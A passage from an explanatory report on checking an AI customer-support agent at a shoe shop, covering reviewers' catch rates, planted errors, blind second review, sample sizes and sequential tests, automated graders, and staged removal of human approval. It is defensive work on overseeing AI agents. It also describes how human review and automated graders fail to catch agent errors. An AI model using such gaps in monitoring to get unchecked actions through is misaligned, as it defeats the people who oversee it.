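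Useful drafts saved writing time, but reading them took up most of the time saved, and total time didn't clearly differ. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages they used drafts for may have been different in kind from the others.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) also found no change in reading, writing or reply times at Stanford, according to Hu and colleagues. Clinicians there did report a lower workload and less exhaustion. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts save about 20 seconds per message, but that the mental effort of reviewing them may offset this.

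Recent estimates sound better but don't measure time. The urgent-care journal JUCM reports that in Dartmouth's study of more than 610,000 patient messages, the best models cut clinicians' expected editing workload by 25% to 26%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) leaves measuring actual editing time to future work.

For the shoe shop, these times also help show whether reviewers read the drafts. At four words a second, a 100-word draft takes 25 seconds to read. A reviewer who approves it five seconds after opening it can't have read it all, let alone checked the order. A long delay is much weaker evidence that she did read it, since she may have been doing something else.

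### From hospitals to shops

Reviewing a drafted reply is much the same task in a hospital and a shop. In both, a busy person opens a message, sees a fluent draft and has to decide whether checking it is worth the effort. Physicians' disagreement about which drafts are usable probably carries over to customer service, because taste in wording isn't a medical matter. The finding that reading a draft takes time probably carries over too.

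The levels of use in these pilots probably don't carry over to customer service. Most of the pilots used GPT-4 or older models, and refund rules are simpler than medical advice. The Dutch software also prevented clinicians from sending a draft immediately, whereas CommSlayer's approval card has a button for that. Support workers may see hundreds of drafts a day, while Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues put clinicians' daily load at up to 20 messages. So a shop can expect a much higher acceptance rate than a hospital, and some of the difference will come from less careful reading.

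A support worker may also have less reason than a clinician to check carefully. The clinician answers for the patient's treatment, while the support worker may never hear what became of a wrong refund. But she can often check a draft faster than a clinician can. If the order record and the refund rule are on the same screen, she can see in seconds that the customer wrote on day 41. The shop therefore can't rely on the catch rates in these studies and has to measure its own.

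### Planted errors

The shop can measure its reviewers' catch rate by putting drafts with known errors into their queue. A supervisor takes a ticket with a settled answer and changes one detail of a good draft, such as writing "card" instead of "store credit" or "45 days" instead of "30 days". In some drafts she leaves out one of the customer's questions, because omissions are hard to notice. The software must stop these drafts from reaching a customer even if the reviewer approves them. After the reviewer decides, the software shows the reviewer the error and the correct draft, so that the customer still gets a reply.

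If the shop plants an error in about one draft in 100, it will have 100 results after ten days. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of the 100 errors. Because of chance, the true catch rate could be anywhere from roughly 50% to 70%. Combined with shop A's other figures, that range gives an error rate between 4.2% and 6.3%, which is precise enough for many decisions. But 100 planted errors are too few to compare ten reviewers or six kinds of error.

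The planted errors have to resemble the AI agent's real ones. If the supervisor writes clumsy mistakes, reviewers will catch nearly all of them and the shop will overestimate how well they catch real errors. The best mistakes to copy are ones that reviewers missed and customers later complained about. Planted errors also need to be rare. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and a reviewer who sees bad drafts that often may start checking more carefully than she normally would.

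The shop should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not where. Telling them may itself make them more alert. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were warned that the AI could err later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't warned. These figures are based on what participants remembered noticing, so they don't show what share of the errors people caught.

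The mammogram experiment shows that researchers can use known errors to measure how often people follow bad advice, but not that planting errors makes reviewers more careful over months of work. Punishing reviewers who miss a planted error could also lead them to protect themselves by flagging everything, which would raise f.

### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another worker judges a sample of drafts without knowing what the first reviewer decided. The sample must include approved drafts, since every escaped error is among them. In shop A, a perfect second reviewer would find that 24% of flagged drafts and 2.3% of approved drafts were wrong. Weighting each figure by its share of all drafts gives the AI agent's error rate, 12.5% × 24% + 87.5% × 2.3% = 5%, without first estimating c or f.

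A second reviewer can miss errors too. If she catches only 60% of the errors that the first reviewer approved, she finds 12 of the 20 in shop A's 1,000 drafts. She therefore needs more time than the first reviewer, as well as the customer's order record and the current rules. She also needs a precise question, such as "Does this reply offer what the rules allow for this order?" Asking "Would you send this?" leaves more room for taste, and so for the kind of disagreement that the New York physicians showed. If the two reviewers still disagree, a third person can decide.

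Hiding whether a person or the AI agent wrote a reply helps, because some people mark down anything they know came from a machine and others trust it too readily. Cao and colleagues similarly hid which AI system had written each draft. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* reports that T-Tech also used blind scoring to judge its support quality, with staff rating resolutions from 0 to 100 against written criteria. This gave the company a measure of quality separate from reviewers' clicks.

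### Deciding before seeing the draft

The shop can also hide the draft until the reviewer has written her own reply. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that found people rely less blindly on AI advice when they must decide before seeing it. The shop also gets an independent reply to compare with the draft, as in a silent run.

Reviewers can still be swayed by an AI's suggestion after making their own judgment. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* judged each case first and still gave up 38 correct answers. It is also unclear how much the order matters. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial from this year in which the AI's help improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs.

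The reviewer could record only her decision before the draft appears, since writing her own full reply each time would cancel the time the drafts save. For the late refund, she would enter "store credit, full amount", which takes a few seconds. If the draft then offers a refund to the card, the software can highlight the mismatch. The shop could require this step for all refunds and for a small random sample of everything else.

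### What the reviewer sees and how much she reviews

*International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. If approving a draft takes one click and correcting it takes two minutes, the shop is giving its reviewers a reason to approve drafts that need correcting.

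Making corrections easier can also introduce errors. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, by editing a draft directly, or by telling the AI what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced errors. A reviewer who tells the AI to "make it store credit" therefore has to reread the whole reply.

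Explanations from the AI don't reliably help reviewers. *AI Consilium* describes a study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when accompanied by a visual explanation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce blind trust when they make the answer easy to check. So the approval card should show the delivery date and the text of the rule, which the reviewer can verify, and not just the AI agent's reasons for thinking a refund is fair.

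The shop could also hide drafts when the AI agent is unsure of them. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians made treatment decisions in a survey. Wrong AI predictions made them less accurate, and withholding those predictions restored some of the lost accuracy. But more patients who needed treatment then went without it than when clinicians worked without AI, perhaps because clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. This effect appeared only among clinicians with no experience of AI. If the shop hides drafts, it should tell reviewers that a missing draft means the AI agent was unsure.

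Reason codes, the short list of reasons for rejecting or changing a draft, help with good drafts that reviewers reject. Suppose they show that 80 of shop A's 95 needless flags were about taste. If the shop stops counting those, f falls from 10% to 1.6%. If its estimate of f were then off by a fifth in either direction, the calculated error rate would range from about 4.5% to 5.5%, compared with 1.0% to 8.7% when f was 10%. T-Tech proposed more detailed feedback of this kind but hasn't reported a test of it. Reason codes can't help with bad drafts that reviewers approve, because a reviewer who misses an error doesn't record a reason for it.

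There is good reason to limit how much each person reviews, but little evidence on where to set the limit. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of research in aviation, medicine and the military that found people skip independent checks more often when they have a lot on their minds. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make experts give in to bad advice more often, but when they did give in, their estimates were further off under time pressure. *Automation Fatigue* (2026), a commentary in Observer, argues that AI suggestions tire contact-centre workers because they must decide whether to follow, ignore or adjust each one. It doesn't give a safe number of drafts per hour.

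Once the shop has planted enough errors, it can look for its own limit by comparing catch rates early and late in a shift. It can also give reviewers fewer drafts to check by not generating them for messages that don't need a reply, such as "thanks, got it." *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that a New York health system generated drafts for every message, although 80% of the messages never got a reply.

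### Reviewers who know the customer

The argument above may overestimate auditors, because a reviewer who knows the customer's history can see that a draft is wrong for that person even though it follows every written rule. In Sharma and colleagues' study, much of the eye doctors' editing of drafts involved adapting general answers to local practice and patients' expectations.

An auditor with only the message and the draft could easily have passed two drafts that clinicians edited in the hospital studies, and attributed the edits to personal preference. In Tai-Seale and colleagues' study, one draft offered a patient a new prescription for a dose that the pharmacy had in stock. The physician worried that the dose was high and that the patient couldn't split it, so she asked what the patient thought. At the Dutch hospital, a draft advised a patient who had had norovirus to wait up to three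 weeks before sending a stool sample. The clinician saw which test the sample was for and advised waiting four weeks.

Mistakes like these would distort the shop's figures. Suppose 20 of the 95 good drafts that shop A's reviewers flagged were in fact wrong for the customer. The AI agent's error rate would then be 7% instead of 5%, and the reviewers would have caught 50 of 70 wrong drafts, or 71%. The auditor would have underrated the reviewers and overrated the AI agent.

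This objection is strongest for companies whose staff look after the same business customers for years. At the shoe shop, whoever is free takes the next ticket and knows the customer mostly from the order record, which an auditor can also read. Knowledge of the customer also helps only if the reviewer stops to use it, and even the very experienced radiologists followed many bad suggestions. The shop can allow for the objection by giving the second reviewer the full account history. After making her own blind judgment, she should also read the first reviewer's reason before anyone records an edit as a matter of taste.

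## How many resolutions should be reviewed before full launch?

To rule out an error rate of 1% or more in one request category with 95% confidence, a company has to check 299 resolutions in that category and find no errors. That number is enough only if reviewers catch every error, errors are independent of each other, and the AI agent doesn't change during the review. These conditions rarely hold, so the company usually needs to check more resolutions. Most vendors skip the calculation and recommend a number of days or an approval rate.

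### Vendors' rules of thumb

Freshdesk suggests watching its AI agent in shadow mode for "a defined period, such as two weeks" and going live once the company is satisfied with the replies. *Change Management for AI Email Support*, by the vendor Robylon, also allows two weeks, during which a person reviews every reply, and requires about 90% of them to be approved. SupportBench's *Support tool pilot plan* allows one or two days. In a project Lishchynska describes, an agent that writes to suppliers had to get about 90% of fields right, and someone responsible for the project had to sign off after several weeks of observation. None of these vendors explains where its figure comes from.

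In *For CX leaders who have been told to deploy AI*, RG (2026), founder of the support-software company Richpanel, recommends testing on about 200 ordinary past cases, because that many measure a success rate of 50% to within 7 points, while 50 cases measure it only to within 14. He adds a second set of 60 to 100 cases that could lose the company money or a customer, or lead to a lawsuit, and the AI agent must take no wrong action on any of them. He also says that two weeks of silent running is usually enough for a mid-sized company, but he doesn't explain how he arrived at that figure.

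The number of days is a poor measure of whether enough resolutions have been reviewed, because request categories differ so much in volume. In two weeks, the shoe shop receives 7,000 order-status questions but only 280 safety and legal complaints. An approval rate of 90% is also hard to interpret, because the rejected drafts could contain greetings that reviewers disliked or refunds that the shop didn't owe. And if reviewers approved 45 of 50 drafts, the long-run approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

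### Ruling out an error rate

Suppose the AI agent gets 1% of order-status resolutions wrong. The chance that it gets one right is 0.99, the chance that it gets two in a row right is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance that it gets 299 in a row right is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So if the shop checks 299 resolutions and finds no errors, either the error rate is below 1% or the shop has seen a result that would happen less than 5% of the time with an error rate of 1% or more.

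For any error rate p, the shop needs enough resolutions n that (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n comes to roughly 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also means that after n resolutions without an error, the shop can rule out error rates above about 3/n.

The shop can allow for an error or two if it checks more resolutions:

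| Error rate to rule out | No errors allowed | One error allowed | Two errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Allowing one error at the 1% level requires another 174 reviews. This can be worth doing because even a very good agent makes occasional mistakes. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of completing 299 resolutions without an error. With one error allowed in 473, its chance of passing rises to 92%. The shop has to choose how many errors to allow before reviews begin, for reasons explained below.

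Accepting less confidence reduces the number of resolutions to review. At 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software agents trained by reward, gives 45, 77 and 105 trials as the equivalent of the 5% row. At 99% confidence, ruling out a 5% error rate takes 90 resolutions without an error, and ruling out 1% takes 459.

Even if a review finds no errors, the agent may still make many after launch. The shop handles 182,500 order-status questions a year, so an error rate just under 1% would mean about 1,800 wrong answers. Salesforce had fewer than 150 conversations to read in its first week. Even if its staff had found no errors, they could only have ruled out error rates above about 2%.

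### Measuring an acceptance rate takes a different sum

Sometimes the shop wants to measure a rate, not just check whether it exceeds a limit. Suppose it expects an acceptance rate of about 90% and wants to measure it to within 3 percentage points. The usual formula, n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03², gives 385 drafts. The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level, and 0.9 × 0.1 measures how much individual results vary. RG's margin of 7 points for 200 cases assumes a rate of 50%, where results vary most. At 90%, 200 cases give a margin of about 4 points.

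Such a measurement would show that reviewers accept between 87% and 93% of drafts, but not whether 1% of the shop's customers are getting wrong answers, because reviewers accept some bad drafts and reject some good ones.

The formula also fails for very high and very low rates. With no errors in 59 resolutions, it gives an error rate of zero with a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the agent never makes mistakes. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found in simulations that ranges from this formula contained the true value far less often than they should. The Wilson interval, which in effect adds about two successes and two failures to the data, did better, as did the Clopper-Pearson interval, the exact method used for the table above.

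Comparing the AI agent with people takes even more reviews. Robylon advises moving to the next phase only when results are at least as good as the human baseline. But a tester needs about 3,679 trials per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 0.5%, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a study of safety tests for AI models. Showing that a single rate is below 1% takes 299 trials. RG suggests having reviewers score how support workers handled 50 of the same past cases. This helps check whether the bar is realistic, but 50 cases can't show that the AI agent is at least as good as the workers unless it does much better than they do.

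### A separate count for each request category

Suppose the shop checks 300 resolutions drawn at random from its whole inbox and finds no errors. For all requests together, it can rule out an error rate of 1%. For individual categories, it has much less evidence:

| Request category | Tickets a day | Expected number in a mixed sample of 300 | Error rate that a clean mixed sample rules out | Days to get 300 in this category | Days to get 2,995 |
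|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 500 | 150 | 2.0% | 0.6 | 6 |
| Returns | 250 | 75 | 3.9% | 1.2 | 12 |
| Refunds | 150 | 45 | 6.4% | 2 | 20 |
| Account changes | 80 | 24 | 12% | 3.8 | 37 |
| Safety or legal complaints | 20 | 6 | 39% | 15 | 150 |

The shop can collect 300 order-status resolutions in less than a day, but needs 15 days to collect 300 complaints. For complaints, reviewers would check whether the AI agent handed the conversation to a person, as it is meant to. A support team in an example from Richpanel reviews 240 conversations a month, enough to measure a 90% pass rate to within 3.8 percentage points. But the team handles about 30 kinds of request, so it reviews an average of only about eight conversations of each kind.

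The categories also need to be narrow enough to show which customers are affected. tianpan.co's *Shadow to Autopilot* (2026), an engineer's blog post, warns that a 20% drop in accuracy for a tenth of users hardly shows in the overall figure. If that meant a drop of 20 percentage points for the shop's Spanish-speaking customers, the overall rate would fall by two points, less than the 3-point margin from 385 drafts. The post recommends judging a shadow period by whether it has covered every important kind of input, not by its length in days.

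The more categories the shop tests, the more likely it is that a bad one will pass by luck. If all five had an error rate of exactly 1%, and the shop required 299 clean resolutions in each, the chance that at least one would pass is 22%. Requiring 459 in each would lower that chance to about 5%. The larger sample makes sense if the shop will launch all five together and one bad category would be a serious problem.

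The shop may not have enough staff time to review equal samples from each group of tickets. Robylon recommends checking more of the risky tickets, including nearly every refund above a set amount, and keeping a random sample for comparison. The shop can still estimate the AI agent's overall error rate by calculating the rate in each group and weighting it by that group's share of real traffic. If it simply adds up the errors, the extra refunds will make the agent look worse than it is.

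### Separate limits for minor and severe errors

A refund paid to the wrong person should count for more than a missing tracking link. Zingtree's *Human-in-the-Loop AI*, a vendor's guide, sorts mistakes into four levels: trivial (wrong store hours), recoverable (a wrong subscription change), painful (a wrong refund above a threshold), and severe (bad medical or financial guidance).

The shop could apply two limits to the same refund resolutions, for example 5% for minor errors and 0.1% for severe ones, such as paying the wrong amount or the wrong person. If it reviewed 300 refunds, it could find as many as eight minor errors and still rule out a rate of 5%. Finding no severe errors in those 300 would only rule out a rate of 1%. To meet the 0.1% limit, the shop would have to review 2,995 refunds, or 20 days' worth, without finding a severe error.

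Converting the rate of severe errors into a yearly count makes it easier to choose a limit. At 150 refunds a day, a 1% rate means about 550 severe errors a year, and 0.1% means about 55. If a typical error costs the shop $80, 55 of them cost about $4,400 a year, which the shop may be able to accept. RG argues that wrong actions should always be reported as counts, because a 2% rate sounds acceptable until it is restated as 200 unauthorised payments in 10,000 conversations.

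Kaur also offers a way to derive the confidence level from costs. Suppose launching a bad agent would cost the shop 100 times as much as delaying a good one, and the shop considers either equally likely before testing. Launch then makes sense only if an error-free test shifts the odds toward a good agent by a factor of 100. If "bad" means a 1% error rate and "good" means 0.5%, this takes 915 resolutions without an error. For 0.1% and 0.05%, it takes 9,204. These numbers are larger than those in the earlier table partly because a 1% agent and a 0.5% agent are hard to tell apart. The shop has to guess the costs too, but using this method requires it to state those guesses explicitly.

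### Correcting for errors that reviewers miss

If reviewers check 299 resolutions and report no errors, the shop has ruled out a 1% rate of errors that reviewers notice. This limits ec, the error rate e multiplied by the catch rate c, but not e itself. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, the AI agent could be wrong in almost 1.7% of resolutions.

If reviewers catch 60% of errors, the shop must show that the rate of noticed errors is below 0.6% to rule out a true error rate of 1%. That takes 498 resolutions with no noticed errors. The catch rate is only an estimate, however. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could be as low as 50%, and to be cautious the shop would need 598 resolutions. For severe refund errors at the 0.1% level, a 60% catch rate raises the requirement from 2,995 resolutions to 4,992, or about 33 days of refunds.

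The alternative is a blind second review of a smaller sample. About 300 resolutions are enough if the second reviewer catches nearly every error. Which option is cheaper depends on how much longer the second reviewer takes. Ordinary approvals add no cost because the shop is already making them, so it may prefer to wait for 600 of them in a busy category and pay for second review in a small one.

In both cases, the shop should count only confirmed errors. If it counts every edit, even a good agent will almost never reach 300 clean resolutions, because reviewers will change something in many resolutions.

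### Replies, resolutions and bad days

A shop that counts replies instead of resolutions will overestimate how much evidence it has, because replies in the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together. If the AI agent misreads an order at the start, for example, its next three replies will probably be wrong too. Four replies from one conversation therefore provide less evidence than four replies from separate customers.

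The design effect measures how much less information replies from the same resolution provide than independent replies. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies per resolution and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated replies to 1 for replies that are always right or wrong together. With four replies per resolution and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 replies count as about 158 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they count as 75, the number of resolutions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the standard correction for AI tests as a sliding scale between no correlation and perfect correlation.

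Correlation between similar cases can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Who Gets Named* (2026) examined when language models name individual people, using 2,400 answers, 20 to each prompt. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers provided only as much information as about 407 independent ones.

Kaur gives a related example from the documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2, a language model. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful response. Readers can calculate the rate of harm per prompt from these figures, but not the rate per response, and users receive responses. The shop can avoid this confusion by counting a resolution as wrong if any reply or action in it is wrong.

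Counting resolutions isn't enough, because questions from separate customers can share a cause. Suppose order-status questions arrive in groups of 50, each group depending on one delivery run, with a correlation of just 0.05 within each group. The design effect is then 3.45, so 300 resolutions give about as much information as 87 independent ones. They would rule out an error rate of roughly 3.4% instead of 1%, though Kaur cautions that putting the reduced number into the formula is only an approximation. The shop could collect its 300 order-status resolutions before the end of Monday, but it would do better to take 21 or 22 a day for two weeks. The vendors' two weeks makes more sense for covering different days than for reaching a particular count. RG would also include a week from the busiest season, when customers are angrier and raise more problems at once.

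### Looking at the results early

The 5% risk in these calculations assumes that the shop fixes the number of resolutions in advance and checks the results once, but in practice managers look every day. Suppose the shop plans to review 299 resolutions but will continue to 473 if it finds one error, since the table allows one error in 473. An agent with a 1% error rate then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

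Restarting the count after every error is much worse. If the shop waits for 299 clean resolutions in a row, an agent with a 1% error rate is certain to pass eventually. On average, it takes about 1,900 resolutions, which is less than four days for order status.

A sequential test lets the shop look after every resolution without this problem. The best-known version, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, keeps a running comparison of two possibilities. Suppose the shop would be happy to launch an agent with a 0.2% error rate and wants to reject one with a 1% error rate. It can keep score like this:

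- Add 1 point for each correct resolution.
- Subtract 200 points for each wrong one.
- Launch if the score reaches 373.
- Stop and fix the agent if the score falls to −287.

The 200 comes from the two error rates: a 1% agent is five times as likely to make a mistake as a 0.2% agent, and it takes about 200 correct resolutions to outweigh the evidence from one mistake. An agent passes after 373 resolutions if it makes no mistakes, or after 574 if it makes one. It fails if it makes two mistakes in the first 115. The 1% agent has at most a 5% chance of passing and the 0.2% agent has at most a 10% chance of failing, however often the shop checks the results.

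The good agent would need about 550 resolutions on average and the bad one about 320. A fixed test that gives the good agent a similar chance of passing needs 773 every time, with three errors allowed. *AgentAssay* (2026) reports a similar reduction in a test of whether an AI agent's pass rate has fallen from 90% to 80%. The fixed version takes about 109 trials, while the sequential version takes an average of about 52 if the pass rate hasn't fallen and, by *AgentAssay*'s figures, 34 if it has. Wald's standard approximation gives about 54 in both cases, so it is safer to expect sequential testing to halve the number of trials.

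*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once it has measured a rate precisely enough. In nine trial runs of about 2,000 tests each, it would have skipped 57% to 97% of the tests and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The method assumes that tests come in random order, but live tickets come in the order customers send them, so tickets about Monday's courier trouble arrive together on Monday. The method also becomes more cautious about stopping when a score falls below 1%, to give rare events a chance to occur, but it doesn't do this for high scores. If the shop records a correct reply as 1 and an error as 0, a good agent will score 99% or more, and the software will stop early even though errors are rare. The shop should instead record errors as 1 and correct replies as 0.

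### When a change restarts the count

The shop may find an error after reviewing 250 resolutions, correct the prompt, and still want to count those 250. Strictly speaking, they came from a different AI agent. But the shop would never finish if it started over after every small correction, so it has to judge how much of the agent's behavior each change affects.

| Change | What the shop needs to review again |
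|---|---|
| A new language model, or a prompt that applies to every request | Every category |
| The illness exception moves from day 45 to day 60 | Refunds and returns |
| The courier changes its tracking codes | Order status |
| Someone corrects one help article | Requests for which the search finds that article |

The versions and sources in the log show which resolutions a change affects. During the count, the shop should also switch off any feature that saves reviewers' answers as new knowledge. Model updates are harder to control because, as RG notes, vendors make them on their own schedule. A buyer can ask for notice, or for the right to stay on the old version until the buyer has finished testing the new one.

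Replaying tickets that people have already reviewed saves much of the work of checking a new version of the agent. If the new version reaches the same decision, with the same terms, on 290 of 300 tickets, reviewers need to look at only the ten that changed. Each ticket is worth running several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same message.

This shortcut works less well on tickets that the shop used to find and fix faults, because the new version has in effect been fitted to them. RG recommends setting aside 20% of the test cases and never using them for improvements. The shop should also check some new live tickets. Even 59 resolutions without an error in an affected category would rule out a 5% error rate, so a sample of that size should reveal a change that has gone badly wrong. After a change to the knowledge base, Robylon suggests checking the affected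 kinds of request more closely for two weeks.

Repeated fixes raise the same problem as repeated looks. If none of the fixes helps, the shop is just giving the same agent more attempts. It can allow for this by requiring more clean resolutions on each attempt. To keep the total risk below 5%, it would require 368 on the first attempt, 437 on the second and 505 on the third.

### Can an automated grader do the reviewing?

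A second language model can read every logged draft, even in a sample of 2,995, and mark the ones that look wrong. But it also makes mistakes, so the shop has to compare its judgments with those of human reviewers before relying on it.

Kaizo's *Shadow Scoring*, a vendor's guide to automated quality checks, recommends running the grader in shadow mode too, alongside human reviewers, for a while. Kaizo says graders and reviewers come to agree on facts and procedures within weeks but may never agree on tone, partly because reviewers disagree about it themselves. The shop should therefore accept the grader one criterion at a time. For example, it might trust the grader to check delivery dates against the order record while people still judge whether a reply to an angry customer is appropriate. Kaizo also warns that the grader will sometimes be right when the reviewer is wrong, so a disagreement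 needs a third opinion.

The grader's recall, the share of real errors that it finds, matters most. Measuring it requires a sample of errors, and a good AI agent makes few. In Anglin's example, a grader finds 88% of the errors in a human-labelled sample. If that sample contained 300 errors, the grader's true recall is probably between 84% and 91%. If it contained 30, the range is 72% to 96%. With an AI agent that is wrong 1% of the time, people would have to label about 3,000 resolutions to find even 30 errors. Planting errors is quicker, but the resulting estimate is reliable only if they resemble real ones.

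Suppose the grader reads 10,000 drafts, about ten days' worth, and flags 300. Reviewers check all 300 and confirm 60 errors. If the grader's recall is 88%, there are about 68 errors in total, an error rate of 0.7%. A recall between 72% and 96% would put the rate between 0.6% and 0.8%. This range doesn't account for random variation in the number of confirmed errors.

But the shop may not trust its figure for recall, because the AI agent could make a kind of error that is new to the grader. People can then check 300 of the 9,700 drafts that the grader passed. If they find no errors, up to 1% of those drafts could still be wrong. That would be 97 errors on top of the 60, or almost 1.6% overall. The grader is very good at finding errors to fix, but the error rate the shop can prove still depends mostly on how many drafts people have read.

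Running the same grader several times adds less information than it seems to. A grader without the illness rule, for example, will miss the same bad refund every time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to repeated judgments by one model. If five judgments of the same draft have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

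### When no sample is large enough

Some errors are so harmful that even a 0.1% rate is too high. To show that the AI agent mishandles fewer than one safety complaint in 10,000, the shop would need to review 29,956 complaints without finding an error. At 20 a day, that would take just over four years, and the agent, the products and the rules would have changed long before then. Rare requests also take too long to collect, even at ordinary error rates. If the shop gets two refund requests over $1,000 a week, it needs almost three years to collect 299 of them.

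Kaur shows that for any fixed testing budget, there is an error rate below which finding no errors provides almost no evidence of safety. In such cases, he advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger tests.

The shop can prevent the error, or at least limit the loss, with a rule enforced outside the language model. If the payment system refuses any refund above $100 without a person's approval, nobody has to prove that the agent would never pay $1,000 by mistake. The shop can also estimate how often errors occur by counting a more common warning sign, such as failing to check the delivery date. If the agent skips that check in fewer than 1% of refunds, and only one in ten of those failures leads to a wrong payment, then wrong payments from that cause occur in fewer than 0.1% of refunds. The shop needs separate evidence for the one-in-ten figure.

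Testers can also gather evidence by deliberately trying to provoke the error. According to Kaur, one well-designed attempt can provide more evidence than thousands of ordinary messages, if it usually succeeds against a bad agent and usually fails against a good one. The shop can check this by trying it on a version of the agent known to have the fault. If an expert sends 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, that counts as one attempt, not 100. RG's set of risky cases serves a similar purpose, but he warns against ever reporting its result as a rate, because the cases were chosen for their difficulty.

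Where none of this is enough, the shop should keep approval but can narrow what it applies to. tianpan.co's example of a properly defined scope is transactions under $500 from accounts at least six months old that fit the customer's previous pattern. Similarly, the shop might collect enough evidence to automate refunds of up to $50 within the 30-day period, while a person still approves larger refunds, illness exceptions and anything about safety. Approval doesn't bring the error rate in those cases down to one in 10,000 either. With a catch rate of 60%, reviewers miss 40% of the agent's errors, so a person needs to write the replies to the most dangerous requests.

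## How is approval withdrawn in stages?

The shoe shop can stop reviewing order-status replies while a person still approves refunds, and it can stop reviewing easy refunds before hard ones. In this approach, called selective automation, the AI agent acts alone where its estimated reliability is above a set threshold, and a person handles the rest.

### Category, action and confidence

The simplest way to lift approval is by request category. For example, once order-status requests reach the required number of reviewed resolutions, the shop switches off approval for that category and keeps it on for the others. The weakness is that software has to sort each message before anyone reads it. If a customer writes "where is my refund?" and the software files it under order status, she gets an unreviewed reply about money.

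The shop can also lift approval by type of action. *AI should earn the right to hit send* (Reynar, 2026), an essay from a software vendor, breaks a price enquiry into six steps, from reading the email to sending the answer. Only sending is risky, because a mistake in the other five can still be found before the customer sees anything. The shop might let the AI agent send replies about returns but require approval for every payment. An agent that misread the refund question could then make a bad promise but couldn't pay anyone.

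Finally, the shop can decide case by case whether a draft needs approval, using a score for how likely the draft is to be right. A reply about returning unworn shoes on day 12 would get a high score and be sent without review. The reply to the customer who was in hospital until day 41 should get a low score and wait for a reviewer, though both customers want a refund. This works only if wrong drafts get low scores.

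The three ways work best together because each catches some mistakes the others miss. In this example, a single "no" sends the case to a person.

| Request | Category released? | Action allowed alone? | Score high enough? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my parcel?" | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI agent |
| "Where is my refund?", filed under order status | Yes | No, it needs a payment | Yes | Reviewer |
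| Return on day 12, $40 | Yes | Yes, up to $50 | Yes | AI agent |
| Return on day 41 after a hospital stay | Yes | No, exceptions need approval | No | Reviewer |
| Rash from shoe glue | No | No | Yes | Support worker |

*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which presents a program for checking AI agents' actions, warns that asking a person about every doubtful case trains people to approve alerts without checking them. Its program can therefore also refuse an action without asking anyone. A shop could do the same with a refund to a card that didn't pay for the order, since no reviewer should approve it.

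### Where to set the threshold

Researchers call the share of cases that a system decides alone its coverage, and the error rate among those cases its selective risk. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) notes that Chow studied a "reject option" for uncertain cases as early as 1957.

Suppose the shop has scored 1,000 returns drafts from 0 to 1, and careful second reviewers have found that 60 of them are wrong.

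| Send alone if the score is at least | Drafts sent alone | Wrong drafts among them | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 2 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 0.90 | 600 | 6 | 60% | 1.0% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 20 | 80% | 2.5% |
| 0 (no threshold) | 1,000 | 60 | 100% | 6.0% |

If the shop accepts an error rate of 1%, it sets the threshold at 0.90. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 raises the error rate from 1.0% to 2.5%. The 200 drafts this adds contain 14 errors, a rate of 7%, which is worse than the agent's average. The shop should check the error rate of the added drafts before it lowers a threshold.

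The samples are also small. Six errors in 600 drafts could come from a true error rate of about 2%. By the standard of the previous section, the shop would need 628 drafts above 0.95, with no more than two errors, to rule out an error rate of 1%. It should also set the threshold on one set of drafts and check it on another.

With the threshold at 0.90, reviewers still see 400 drafts, and 54 of those are wrong. The error rate in their queue has risen from 6% to 13.5%, so the acceptance rate will probably fall. A manager who didn't expect this might conclude that the AI agent had got worse.

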